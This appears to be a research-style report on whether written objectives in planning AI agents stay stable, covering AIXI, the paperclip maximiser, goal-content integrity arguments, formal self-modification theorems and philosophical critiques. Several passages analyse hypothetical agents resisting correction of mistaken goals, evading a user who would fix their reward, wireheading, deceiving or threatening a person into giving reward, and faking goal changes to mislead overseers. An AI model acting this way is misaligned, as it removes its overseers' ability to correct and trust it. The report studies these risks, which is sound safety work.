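# How stable are hard-coded objectives in model-based agents?

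## What a hard-coded objective is, and what it means for one to last

A hard-coded objective is a goal that a designer explicitly writes into a machine, as a line of code, a logical formula or a scoring rule. Large neural networks mostly acquire whatever goals they have through training instead. Whether a hard-coded objective lasts depends on how the machine uses it and on what "lasting" means. Discussions of advanced AI often assume that a machine with a written goal would keep it for as long as the machine runs. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to make paperclips and which keeps making them however much it learns.

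### World model, objective, planner

A model-based agent uses a world model to predict the results of its possible actions and picks the action whose predicted result scores best. The world model, which some authors call an ontology, is the agent's internal description of which things exist, what states they can be in and how they change. The objective supplies the scores. In its general form, it is a utility function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or history, whose expected value the agent tries to maximize. The planner is the search procedure that connects the world model and the objective. It generates a course of action, runs it through the world model, scores the result with the objective, and repeats this until it has a best candidate.

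For example, a small factory agent might have a utility function equal to the number of paperclips in the warehouse on Friday evening. It compares two plans. If it keeps the old machine, its world model predicts 1,000 clips with probability 0.9 and, if the machine jams, 500 clips with probability 0.1, for an expected total of 950. If it installs a new machine, the model predicts 2,000 clips with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, for an expected total of 1,240. The agent installs the new machine without considering whether anyone needs the clips.

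Now suppose the agent learns that the new machine fails more often than it thought, with probability 0.6. The expected output of the new machine drops to 860 clips, so the agent keeps the old one. Its beliefs have changed, but its goal has not. A change of goal could have had the same effect. If the agent had its original beliefs but a different objective function, equal to 1 if the warehouse holds at least 500 clips and 0 otherwise, the old machine would score 1 and the new one 0.6. An observer who sees only that the agent now keeps the old machine cannot tell whether its beliefs or its goal changed, so a change in behaviour is not by itself evidence that a goal has changed.

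### From goal conditions to the paperclip maximiser

Early planning programs had written goals in about the simplest form possible. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes a problem solver for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. The solver's world model is a set of statements in first-order logic, such as where the robot is and where each box is. Each possible action, called an operator, has a precondition, a list of statements to add and a list of statements to delete. Moving from *a* to *x* deletes "the robot is at *a*" and adds "the robot is at *x*". Statements the operator doesn't mention stay unchanged.

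The goal is a formula too. "Push a box to place *b*" becomes

$$\exists u\,(BOX(u) \wedge AT(u,b))$$

or in words: there is some object that is a box and is at *b*. The program searches through a tree of possible world models, and at each one a theorem prover tests whether the goal follows from the statements there. If the proof fails, the program takes the leftover pieces of the proof as a measure of what is missing and looks for an operator that would supply it. When the proof succeeds, the search is over.

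A goal of this type is either met or unmet. It cannot express a preference for two boxes over one, or for a plan that will probably work over one that probably won't. A utility function over states can do both, because it assigns each state a number and the planner can weight those numbers by the probabilities of the states. The STRIPS goal is a special case that assigns 1 to every state in which the formula holds and 0 to the rest.

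One can go further and score whole histories. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines utility over the full sequence of an agent's actions and percepts, a percept being whatever the environment sends back after an action. Each time step earns a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, sets how much less the agent values utility one step later, and the total is the sum of the terms $\gamma^{t-1}u_t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, no history can score above 10, and the scores of two histories that agree for their first 49 steps can differ by at most about 0.06. A paperclip count must be rescaled to fit this scheme, for example to the clips made per step as a share of the most the factory could make. With that discount factor, clips made in the far future hardly affect the total.

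Reward is a special case of this. A reward function is a program that turns observations or states into a number at each time step, and a reward-maximising agent adds up the numbers. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

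$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation contains all three parts of a model-based agent and is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the world model. In it, $q$ ranges over every program that, run on a universal computer $U$ with the agent's actions as input, outputs a given sequence of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The sum excludes programs that contradict what the agent has already seen. Each remaining program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The square bracket contains the objective, which is the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums are the planner, which looks ahead through every possible action and response to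 the end of the agent's life.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Another agent may still collect more in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer can run it exactly. It also considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent itself as an object in the world. This matters for stability because an agent that does not appear in its own world model cannot foresee that it or someone else might change its objective. Genewein and colleagues report that a 2025 extension of the theory places the agent inside its environment.

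The objective in AIXI's square bracket gets its content from the reward channel and does not specify a particular goal, such as making paperclips or winning at chess. Hutter reports that a single program approximating AIXI learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is that maximising a sum of received rewards captures "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat AIXI's reliance on an external reward signal as a restriction. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories, where "continuous" means roughly that sufficiently distant events can change the total only a little. The extension excludes an agent whose goal is to make infinitely many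 paperclips, since no finite stretch of history settles whether it succeeds. They note that a best policy often does not exist for goals of that sort.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch illustrates the problem with using a reward signal as a goal by imagining that AIXI receives its reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. The agent can serve Bob, but it can also deceive or threaten him into pushing it. Heinisch pictures the agent as maximising the height of bars on a screen without being able to connect them to any pattern in the world. Heinisch argues that a utility function over the patterns themselves would be safer but strictly harder to write, because the designer must describe those patterns in advance.

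The paperclip maximiser has a goal of this harder sort. Bostrom (2003) introduced it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to argue that a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal might be to serve humanity, or it might be something entirely arbitrary, like manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence with the paperclip goal would resist any attempt to alter that goal. Later in the paper, programmers give a machine this goal through a mistake in its goal system, and it turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

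Bostrom's paperclip machine is the Friday-evening warehouse agent with no deadline and a vastly better world model. Bostrom gives no formula for its goal and does not explain how the machine would tell a paperclip from anything else. He argues that the goal would persist, roughly because a machine that swapped its goal would make fewer clips, but he writes that this reasoning applies to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure with a clearly identified top goal". It need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal at all. The example therefore assumes a particular architecture, and the argument may not apply to machines that lack it.

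### Objectives that an agent consults, and objectives that select it

Having a utility function is, in one sense, trivially easy. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for every history, is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy prescribes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in and could be said to perfectly achieve the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but doesn't search for anything. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a machine is an optimizer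 in this sense is defined by its internal workings rather than its behaviour.

The hard-coded objectives in this report are of this explicit kind, and the planner uses them in every decision. In machine learning, engineers also write objectives, in the form of loss or reward functions, but they use them to train a network. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until the network scores well on the function. Hubinger and colleagues note that once training ends, the network's actions no longer depend on the function.

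One way to tell the two uses apart is to imagine deleting the function from the computer. The planning agent would stop because it could no longer rank plans, but the trained network would run exactly as before.

It is then an open question what the finished network pursues, if anything. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, a network that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things, so training cannot distinguish them. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the first network would head for the doors and the second for the red objects. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the general point that when a trained model does its own planning, its objective is not guaranteed to match the training objective, because the two have to agree only on the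 training data.

Human evolution is the standard example. Natural selection favoured traits that led their bearers, or their bearers' kin, to leave more offspring, a measure biologists call inclusive fitness. It did not give people fitness as a goal. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. They write that some evolved mechanisms probably do work by seeking goals, but that these goals are immediate ones, such as keeping warm or protecting one's infant. Their example is a woman who salts her eggs. In their view, the right question is what mechanism produces the taste for salt and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, not how the salt increases her fitness. A mechanism can keep operating after it stops fitting its environment. *Deep Learning for Physicists*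 mentions contraception, and the taste for sweet food that once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight.

Human indifference to fitness is therefore little direct evidence about an agent that consults a written objective. It would be direct evidence if people had once held fitness as their goal, planned by it, and later dropped it. But people have always sought warmth, sweetness, love and the safety of their children, and their surroundings changed so that these pursuits no longer produce as many descendants as they could. A paperclip agent with a clip counter in its planner, unlike humans, plans by its objective from the start. The human case is relevant to agents that learn. A trained network is related to its reward function roughly as a brain is to natural selection, and the human case shows that a selection process can produce a capable planner whose goals differ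 from the criterion that selected it. The same worry applies to hybrid agents that plan with a learned estimate of a written score.

Writers disagree about how much more than this the comparison with evolution can show. Hubinger and colleagues offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts the existence proof but rejects nearly everything else. It argues that selection acts on genomes, each brain then develops within a single lifetime, and a genome may have no means of specifying an abstract goal that every adult will hold. On this view, because training adjusts the working network itself, evolution's failure to instil fitness as a goal is poor evidence that training must fail with some other goal. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization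 of alignment properties* goes further and reads the case as possible weak evidence that AI would continue to optimise for human values. On the other side, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* defends the factual claim that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, and keeps that claim separate from more controversial ones about AI.

The critics seem to have the stronger argument. Tooby and Cosmides add that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. If they are right, its absence from human brains shows very little about goals that a machine could hold, such as a count of paperclips, which a machine can certainly hold. Experiments on trained models are also more direct evidence about those models than natural history is.

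### Three things "stable" can mean

If an agent has a written objective and plans with it, that objective can be stable in three senses. The written function can stay unchanged, it can keep determining what the agent does, and it can keep referring to the same things. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, and the paperclip agent can illustrate each case. So an argument that an agent would protect its goal from editing shows at most that the written function will stay unchanged.

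A technician who worries about storage space might edit the utility function so that it stops counting at one million clips. The planner would still consult the function at every decision, and "paperclip" would still refer to paperclips, but the written objective would have changed. An agent that was about to buy a second factory might no longer expect any gain from it. The agent could also make such an edit itself. Everitt and colleagues describe a generally intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and earns reward for legal moves and wins. Because of a bug, it can type a command in place of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether a planning agent would send that command depends on whether it scores the result with the old function or the new one.

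A utility function can also stay unchanged but stop affecting what the agent does. To save planning time, an agent might store a routine that feeds wire to machine three whenever wire arrives. The routine produced more clips than any alternative when the agent stored it, and it now runs without any planning. Then machine three wears out and turns the wire into scrap. The agent would find that machine four does better if it called its utility function, but no part of the program does so. Clip production falls to nothing, even though the function and the meaning of its terms haven't changed. Everitt and colleagues model this kind of change separately from edits to the goal, and call it policy modification. An action determines the policy that the agent will follow from the next step on, while its utility function and beliefs stay the same. This category also includes a Mars rover that drives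 into a rock and damages its own computer.

Reference can also fail, even when the function is unchanged and the planner still follows it. Suppose the function counts whatever objects the world model labels "paperclip", and engineers replace the agent's image recogniser with a newer one trained on shop catalogues. The new recogniser applies the label to photographs of paperclips as well as to real ones. The agent still chooses the plan with the highest count, but the best plan is now to buy a printer and print photographs of paperclips. STRIPS had the same gap on a smaller scale. Nilsson and Fikes remark of their box-pushing formula that its predicates have "the obvious interpretation". They do to a human reader, but the theorem prover has only the symbols BOX and AT. The process that enters statements into the world model is what connects these symbols to boxes on a floor. If a faulty camera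 routine enters a shadow at place *b* as a box, the proof still succeeds, but the robot has no box to push.

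## Why an agent that plans with its goal would keep it

A planning agent can score an edit to its own utility function in advance, just as it scores any other action. The usual argument for stable goals is that such an edit will nearly always score badly. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the idea but called it "goal-content integrity", because he disliked the word "drive" for suggesting a felt urge.

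### The argument, premise by premise

Neither writer numbers his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The agent takes the action that it expects to serve its goal best, and it judges this by the goal it has when it chooses.
2. Its possible actions include changing its own goal, and allowing or preventing a change by someone else.
3. Its world model covers the agent itself, so it can predict how it would behave with a different goal.
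4. With a different goal, it would do less for its present one.
5. So, by its present goal, changing scores worse than keeping, and the agent keeps the goal.

The argument depends mostly on Premise 1. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) illustrates this premise with a paperclip machine that considers switching to thumbtacks. The machine has not switched yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and making thumbtacks would lead to very few. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 conference talk, gives a more drastic example. If a book-loving agent acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist, it works against its old goal rather than just ceasing to serve it.

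Omohundro treats self-modification as an especially sensitive kind of action because a faster algorithm improves everything the agent does afterwards, and a subtly altered goal spoils it. He therefore expects such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to make their goals explicit. A designer may have left the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm that later versions of the agent will want to rewrite. The agent should state its present goal clearly if those rewrites are to serve it.

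Omohundro thinks this clarifying ends in a utility function. He takes the expected utility theorem to show that an agent must behave as if it maximised some expected utility or else be open to exploitation. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it burns fuel driving in circles and ends up no better off. The step to a utility function is the weakest in the argument. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh object that people are also exploitable in theory but mostly avoid losing money repeatedly. They add that an agent without a utility function might reasonably judge it dangerous to acquire one, since a strict maximiser sacrifices whatever its function leaves out. They accept that an AI could develop Omohundro's drives, but think the claim that it very likely would depends on further assumptions.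 The argument doesn't need this step for an agent with a hard-coded utility function, because the designer has already supplied one.

Bostrom gives a shorter version of the argument. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. Final goals, which this report calls terminal goals, are those the agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom restricts the argument to these because an intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns, as the warehouse agent did when it gave up on the new machine. He also considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to other hardware may give little weight to preserving any particular copy, so long as something with the same goal continues to exist.

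Philosophers have since found weaker support for the argument. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices those desires would tend to favour. Of the five items on Bostrom's list (survival, goal preservation, self-improvement, technology and resources), Gallow finds a bias only towards goal preservation. The bias may be slight. It means that an agent with ten options picks the favoured one with a probability above one in ten, so that choice need not be very likely. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, go further and deny that instrumental rationality requires goal preservation at all.

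Premise 4 is a prediction about the world, and it can be false. Omohundro makes it an explicit condition in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he argues that a system whose goal is to play good chess should resist changing that goal if the change means it will play less chess. The argument does not apply to a change that would lead to more chess.

### Three ways to score a rewrite

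In 2016 Everitt and colleagues put the argument into mathematical form. In their model every action has two parts,

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\; u_{t+1})$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is something the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will plan with from the next step on. An agent that leaves itself alone picks $u_{t+1}=u_t$. The version for policy modification, in which the agent picks its next policy $\pi_{t+1}$ directly, needs a small technical repair. A policy here is a rule whose outputs include other policies, and if every policy could be an output, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. So the agent chooses among names for policies, such as program texts, and some policies have no name.

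The agent in this model is deliberately more powerful than a realistic one, since it can make any rewrite at any time without giving anything up. If even this agent makes no harmful rewrite, the result also holds for agents with fewer opportunities.

What the agent does with its freedom depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions. With $h_k$ for the history of moves and percepts up to step $k$, they are

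$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The formulas differ in two places. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$, while the other two agents use their current one, $u_t$. The subscript on the expectation shows which policy the agent expects to make its later choices. "Present" means the agent predicts every later action from its present policy, regardless of any change it makes to itself today. "Actual" means it predicts each later action from the policy it will actually have at that step.

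Suppose the chess program that can set its own utility function to "always 1" earns 0.5 a step by the original function when it plays honestly. After the change, it rates every move equally, so it types more or less anything and earns 0.05 a step by the original function. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on all the steps add up to 10, so honest play is worth 5.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves from | Honest play | Rewrite |
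|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the function it will have then | its present policy | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | the function it has now | its present policy | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | the function it has now | the policy it will have then | 5 | 0.95 |

The hedonistic agent scores every step after the rewrite as 1 and arrives at a total of 10. The ignorant agent keeps its old standard but wrongly expects to go on playing good chess, so it sees no difference. The realistic agent counts 0.5 for the present step, assuming it still makes a decent move while it rewrites itself, and 0.05 for each later step. The later steps have a total weight of 9, so its total is $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$. All three agents would actually get 0.95 from the rewrite by the original function, but only the realistic agent predicts this.

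These figures assume that the agent can move and rewrite in the same step, as in the formal model. If the rewrite command used up a turn that earned nothing, the realistic agent's score would fall to 0.45 and the ignorant agent's to 4.5. The ignorant agent would then choose not to rewrite, but only to avoid losing one move. The hedonistic agent would still expect 10, because its new function also scores the step on which the rewrite takes effect.

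### What the theorems prove

Theorem 14 shows that for a hedonistic agent, a policy that switches the utility function to "always 1" at every step is optimal, whatever else the agent does in the world. No step can earn more than 1, and the rewritten function gives 1 every time, so no policy can achieve a higher total. The theorem doesn't establish what such an agent does next. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a "survival agent", which cares only about staying in existence to keep receiving perfect scores and could be hard to stop. They compare it to computer viruses, which are very simple survival agents. But the agent might equally be indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open when each outcome would occur.

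According to Theorem 15, an ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Suppose two policies make the same move and differ only in the successor they install. The next percept depends only on the move, the utility function does not depend on modifications, and the agent expects to behave the same way afterwards under both policies. Every term in the two sums is therefore equal. This indifference is dangerous because an agent that sees no difference between keeping its program and wrecking it may do either. Everitt and colleagues expect this of agents whose world model places them outside the world, where no action can affect them. AIXI, which cannot represent itself as an object in its environment, has such a world model.

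Theorem 16 is the positive result. If a realistic agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its original utility function $u_1$, then every later policy it installs also acts optimally by $u_1$. The proof is by induction, and the starting policy is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent's policy at some later step still chooses optimally by $u_1$, and the agent considers a successor that would act suboptimally by $u_1$ after some possible percept. Installing the original policy instead would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after that one. Because the agent gives every percept a probability above zero, the successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy. An optimal policy would therefore reject this successor, so the next policy also acts optimally.

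The theorem guarantees that the agent will keep acting well by the standard of its original utility function, but the agent may still edit that function. A realistic chess agent might replace $u_1$ with a function that halves every utility, since it would still make the same choices. It might also rewrite its code to run faster. It could even install a successor that would play absurdly in positions that will never arise, because the theorem covers only the histories that the agent can reach.

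This also doesn't protect the utility function's inputs. The chess agent's original utility is the reward it receives from the chess program. Everitt and colleagues note that their result leaves open whether the agent would tamper with the program to make it report wins that never happened.

A weaker version of the theorem already existed. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) describes an agent that chooses its action and its next policy together to maximize expected value. Proposition 4 states that this agent never changes its policy. The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better at some moment, it would have to be strictly better after at least one possible observation, but the agent's policy already picks the best continuation after every observation. Hibbard assumes a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's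 program. He also assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, which he considers reasonable because a change that brings no gain isn't worth the effort. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program, similarly rewrites itself only after proving that the new version is strictly better.

Everitt and colleagues drop the rule about ties. Hibbard had shown that at least one optimal policy doesn't modify itself. They show that every optimal policy of a realistic agent is harmless when it comes to self-modification, however the agent breaks ties. This matters in practice because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which have countless ruinous policies that they rate as highly as the non-modifying one. Proving that a safe optimal policy exists therefore doesn't assure a designer that the agent will follow it.

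Even so, Everitt and colleagues rightly call part of their result "nearly tautological". They measure an agent's performance by the expected $u_1$-utility of what it actually goes on to do, and the realistic value function is a step-by-step definition of the same quantity. It is therefore unsurprising that an agent which maximises this quantity also scores well on it. The claim that the agent's successors also do well does need proof.

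The formal work therefore shifts the question to whether a given machine has realistic values, which depends on how it was built. Omohundro claimed in his talk that the pressures he describes apply equally to neural networks, theorem provers and every other architecture. Theorem 14 shows that this is too broad, because a hedonistic agent of any intelligence has no reason to protect its goal. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who follow the habits of reinforcement learning could easily build such an agent. Premise 1 is a design choice rather than part of what planning is, and so is Premise 3. Later summaries sometimes blur the two premises. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the 2016 paper by tying safety to a single condition, that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, and only afterwards adds that ignorant agents run a risk. Ignorant agents meet that condition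 too, so safety also requires the agent to forecast its own later behaviour correctly.

### What the proof assumes, and Bostrom's exceptions

Theorem 16 assumes a perfect optimiser, which always finds the best action and knows how each rewrite would change it. An agent that reasons imperfectly might damage its goal by mistake. The theorem also requires what Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence, which means that the agent's beliefs and utility function may depend on its actions in the world and its observations, but not on the record of its modifications. Without this condition the induction fails, because a successor that chooses worse actions could still bring about a better world just by being installed.

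Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later split the condition into three. They draw the agent's situation as a causal diagram, with arrows showing what can influence what, and each condition is a set of missing arrows. The reward function must be private, meaning that it cannot directly affect the state of the world. It must be uninformative, meaning that it gives no information about how the world will develop. It must also be state-based, meaning that the reward at any step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on which reward function the agent has then. When all three conditions hold, the only reason an agent of the realistic type can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

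Four years before the theorem, Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. Omohundro listed three, which overlap with Bostrom's. In nearly all of these situations, one of the three conditions fails.

If an agent's goal isn't private, the agent can have reason to change it as a signal, because others will treat the agent according to the goal they see. Suppose that strong opponents will play the chess program only if its code visibly gives some weight to fair play, and that against them the amended program would earn 0.7 a step by its original function. Amending the code then scores $0.5 + 9 \times 0.7 = 6.8$, against 5 for staying as it is, so a realistic agent makes the change because it serves the old goal. Bostrom's example is an agent that adopts keeping its commitments as a final goal, and lets others verify this, so that they'll do business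 with it. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a hostile version, in which an agent adds a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and shows it to possible attackers.

Miller and colleagues describe when an agent would change its own utility function. It must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how others treat it, and they must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. In one example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she plays nicely in a game. Once she has done so, giving her the reward would only set back the AI's goal, so she doesn't believe the promise and plays meanly. The AI would be better off if it visibly changed its goal to one that breaking the promise would harm. Promises between people often rest on reputation instead, but Miller and colleagues argue that reputation works less well for a machine that can rewrite itself,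 because after cheating one partner it could rewrite itself again to win the next one's trust.

They also tell a story about how far this could go. A paperclip machine expects its programmers to switch it off, so it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips. Later it splits the weight three ways, among paperclips, the programmers and the flourishing of humanity. When it becomes strong enough to turn everybody into paperclips, it no longer wants to. Eventually it meets thousands of rival machines from other civilisations, and each of them keeps giving up a little more of its original goal to improve its bargaining position. Paperclips end up with a small percentage of the weight. The story gives no payoffs to check, but its logic is sound. Under Premise 1, the machine judges each change by the goal it has at the time, so a long series of sensible changes can leave little of the goal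 it started with. A machine that foresaw the whole series would count it against taking the first step.

How much the signalling exception matters depends on how powerful the agent is relative to others and whether they can check its goal. Miller and colleagues don't expect a machine that quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else to change its goal for this reason. A machine that can fake the change has no reason to make it either. They remark that in their story, the machine's best option at the beginning was to keep its goal and fool everybody. But the assumption that the goal is private is plainly false for a machine whose owners read its code and can turn it off.

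An agent with preferences about its own goals violates the requirement that rewards be state-based. Bostrom imagines an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Omohundro describes an agent whose utility is the total time its stored utility function has the value zero. This agent does best by overwriting the function. He doubts that anyone would want to build such a system. The case can't arise for a paperclip counter or a chess program, because their goals don't refer to the goals themselves.

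Bostrom lists other people's preferences about an agent's goals as a separate exception, but it can fall into either category. If people reward the agent for having a goal they like, its goal affects the world and isn't private. If the agent wants people to have what they want, and they want the agent to be compassionate, its own goal is part of what it scores.

One exception is that an agent may delete part of its goal to free memory. A paperclip agent might have a thousand pages in its utility function on how to grade clips made of metals that it will almost certainly never come across. If those pages take up memory that it could use for planning, it has a reason to delete them. In a sense this is also a failure of privacy, since the size of the function affects what the machine can do. The 2016 model can't represent this exception because computation in that model uses no resources. The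 exception barely threatens the goal, since the agent deletes only what it expects never to need, and its behavior hardly changes by the original standard.

Nothing on Bostrom's list clearly corresponds to the requirement that the reward function be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues (2021) give the example of an agent that modifies its reward function because it might learn something useful from the user's reaction. The closest point in Bostrom is a footnote on evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. If such an agent believes that similar agents elsewhere choose much as it does, it might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so is evidence that they have too. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had the altruistic goal, without changing its actual one.

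A counterexample from Gallow shows that the argument also assumes the agent can make any move without changing its goal, as it can in the 2016 model. Suppose an agent wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing left changes its only desire to pressing the right button as often as possible, and pressing right changes the desire back. If the agent protects its goal, it never presses left. If it presses left, it loses the goal, presses right, regains the goal and presses left again, so half of its presses are on the left. No one is reading this agent's code, and its goal refers only to buttons, but it cannot press left without being changed. Useful actions that also change the agent don't seem especially unusual. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child although they don't particularly like children, because they expect to love the child once it is there.

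These cases narrow Omohundro's and Bostrom's conclusion but don't refute it, since both allow exceptions in their own accounts. A realistic agent changes its goal when it expects the change to serve its current goal, and how often that happens depends on its surroundings.

### Keeping a mistaken goal

The proof does not depend on what the goal is, so if the designers wrote the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to replace it, for the same reason it would resist a vandal. Everitt and colleagues list this as the first of three drawbacks of their result. The second affects designers who want the utility function to improve as the agent learns what people value. If they do this by letting the initial function change over time, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. The third affects designers who make agents try actions that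 look inferior, because otherwise an agent can get stuck with a wrong world model. Such exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove it from its own program.

In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues built a small example of an agent with a mistaken goal. The agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock in the goal area and takes away 1 for each diamond. If the agent passes over the tile where a user stands, the user corrects the function. An agent that scores the future with its current function and correctly predicts its own later behaviour will expect that, after the correction, it would clear out the rocks and bring in diamonds, which its current function counts as a loss. So its best plan is to walk around the user and collect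 rocks. It also avoids the tiles that would let it alter the reward function itself.

In the same paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans as if its present goal would govern all its later actions. This agent lets the user correct it because it has no reason to avoid correction, but it also has no reason to guard its goal against accidents. They recommend choosing between the two designs based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

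## Whether rationality or reflection could lead an agent to drop its goal

According to the argument for stable goals, an agent that gives up its goal makes a planning error, like throwing away one's tools halfway through a job. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that this is an error. Other critics think that an agent able to examine its own goals would see that a goal like making paperclips is pointless and adopt a better one. Both objections seem to fail against a machine that plans by scoring the whole future with a written utility function, but they have some force against other kinds of agents.

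### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish two senses of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, and ends-rationality is choosing the ends themselves on the basis of reasons. A burglar who packs the right lockpick is means-rational, even if he has no good reason to burgle. If he gives up burglary because it ruins people's lives, he is using ends-rationality. Omohundro and Bostrom want an argument that works for almost any goal, including goals that no reason supports, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. To show that an agent would be irrational to give up its goal, they therefore need to identify a rule of means-rationality that it would break by doing so.

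According to Southan, Ward and Semler, an agent breaks no requirement of rationality by abandoning a goal. Suppose Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She abandons this goal on Monday night, when nobody is offering her cake, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She never failed to take the means to a goal she had at the time, because she had no cake to accept on Monday night and no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

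Southan and his co-authors don't dispute that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. They claim only that means-rationality also permits the agent to drop the goal. An agent might have other reasons to keep a goal. Losing it might make the agent's life worse, or the agent might believe that its new goal would lead it to do wrong. But a defender of Bostrom's thesis can't rely on either reason, because an arbitrary superintelligence might have no well-being to lose and the thesis does not assume that there are moral facts.

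Critics answer with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. On the first day she can press a "goal preserve" button. If she doesn't, she knows she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. She paints all day and doesn't press it. According to the timing argument, she has done nothing irrational, because she worked toward the goal while she had it and no longer had it when she stopped. The critics say she makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping her goal is necessary to get one. On their view, irrationality consists in refusing a necessary means, regardless of when the resulting failure occurs.

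Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure today that she will lack something she needs tomorrow, for example by pouring away the rest of the paint. But they make an exception when what she will lack is the goal itself, because she then never fails at a goal she still has.

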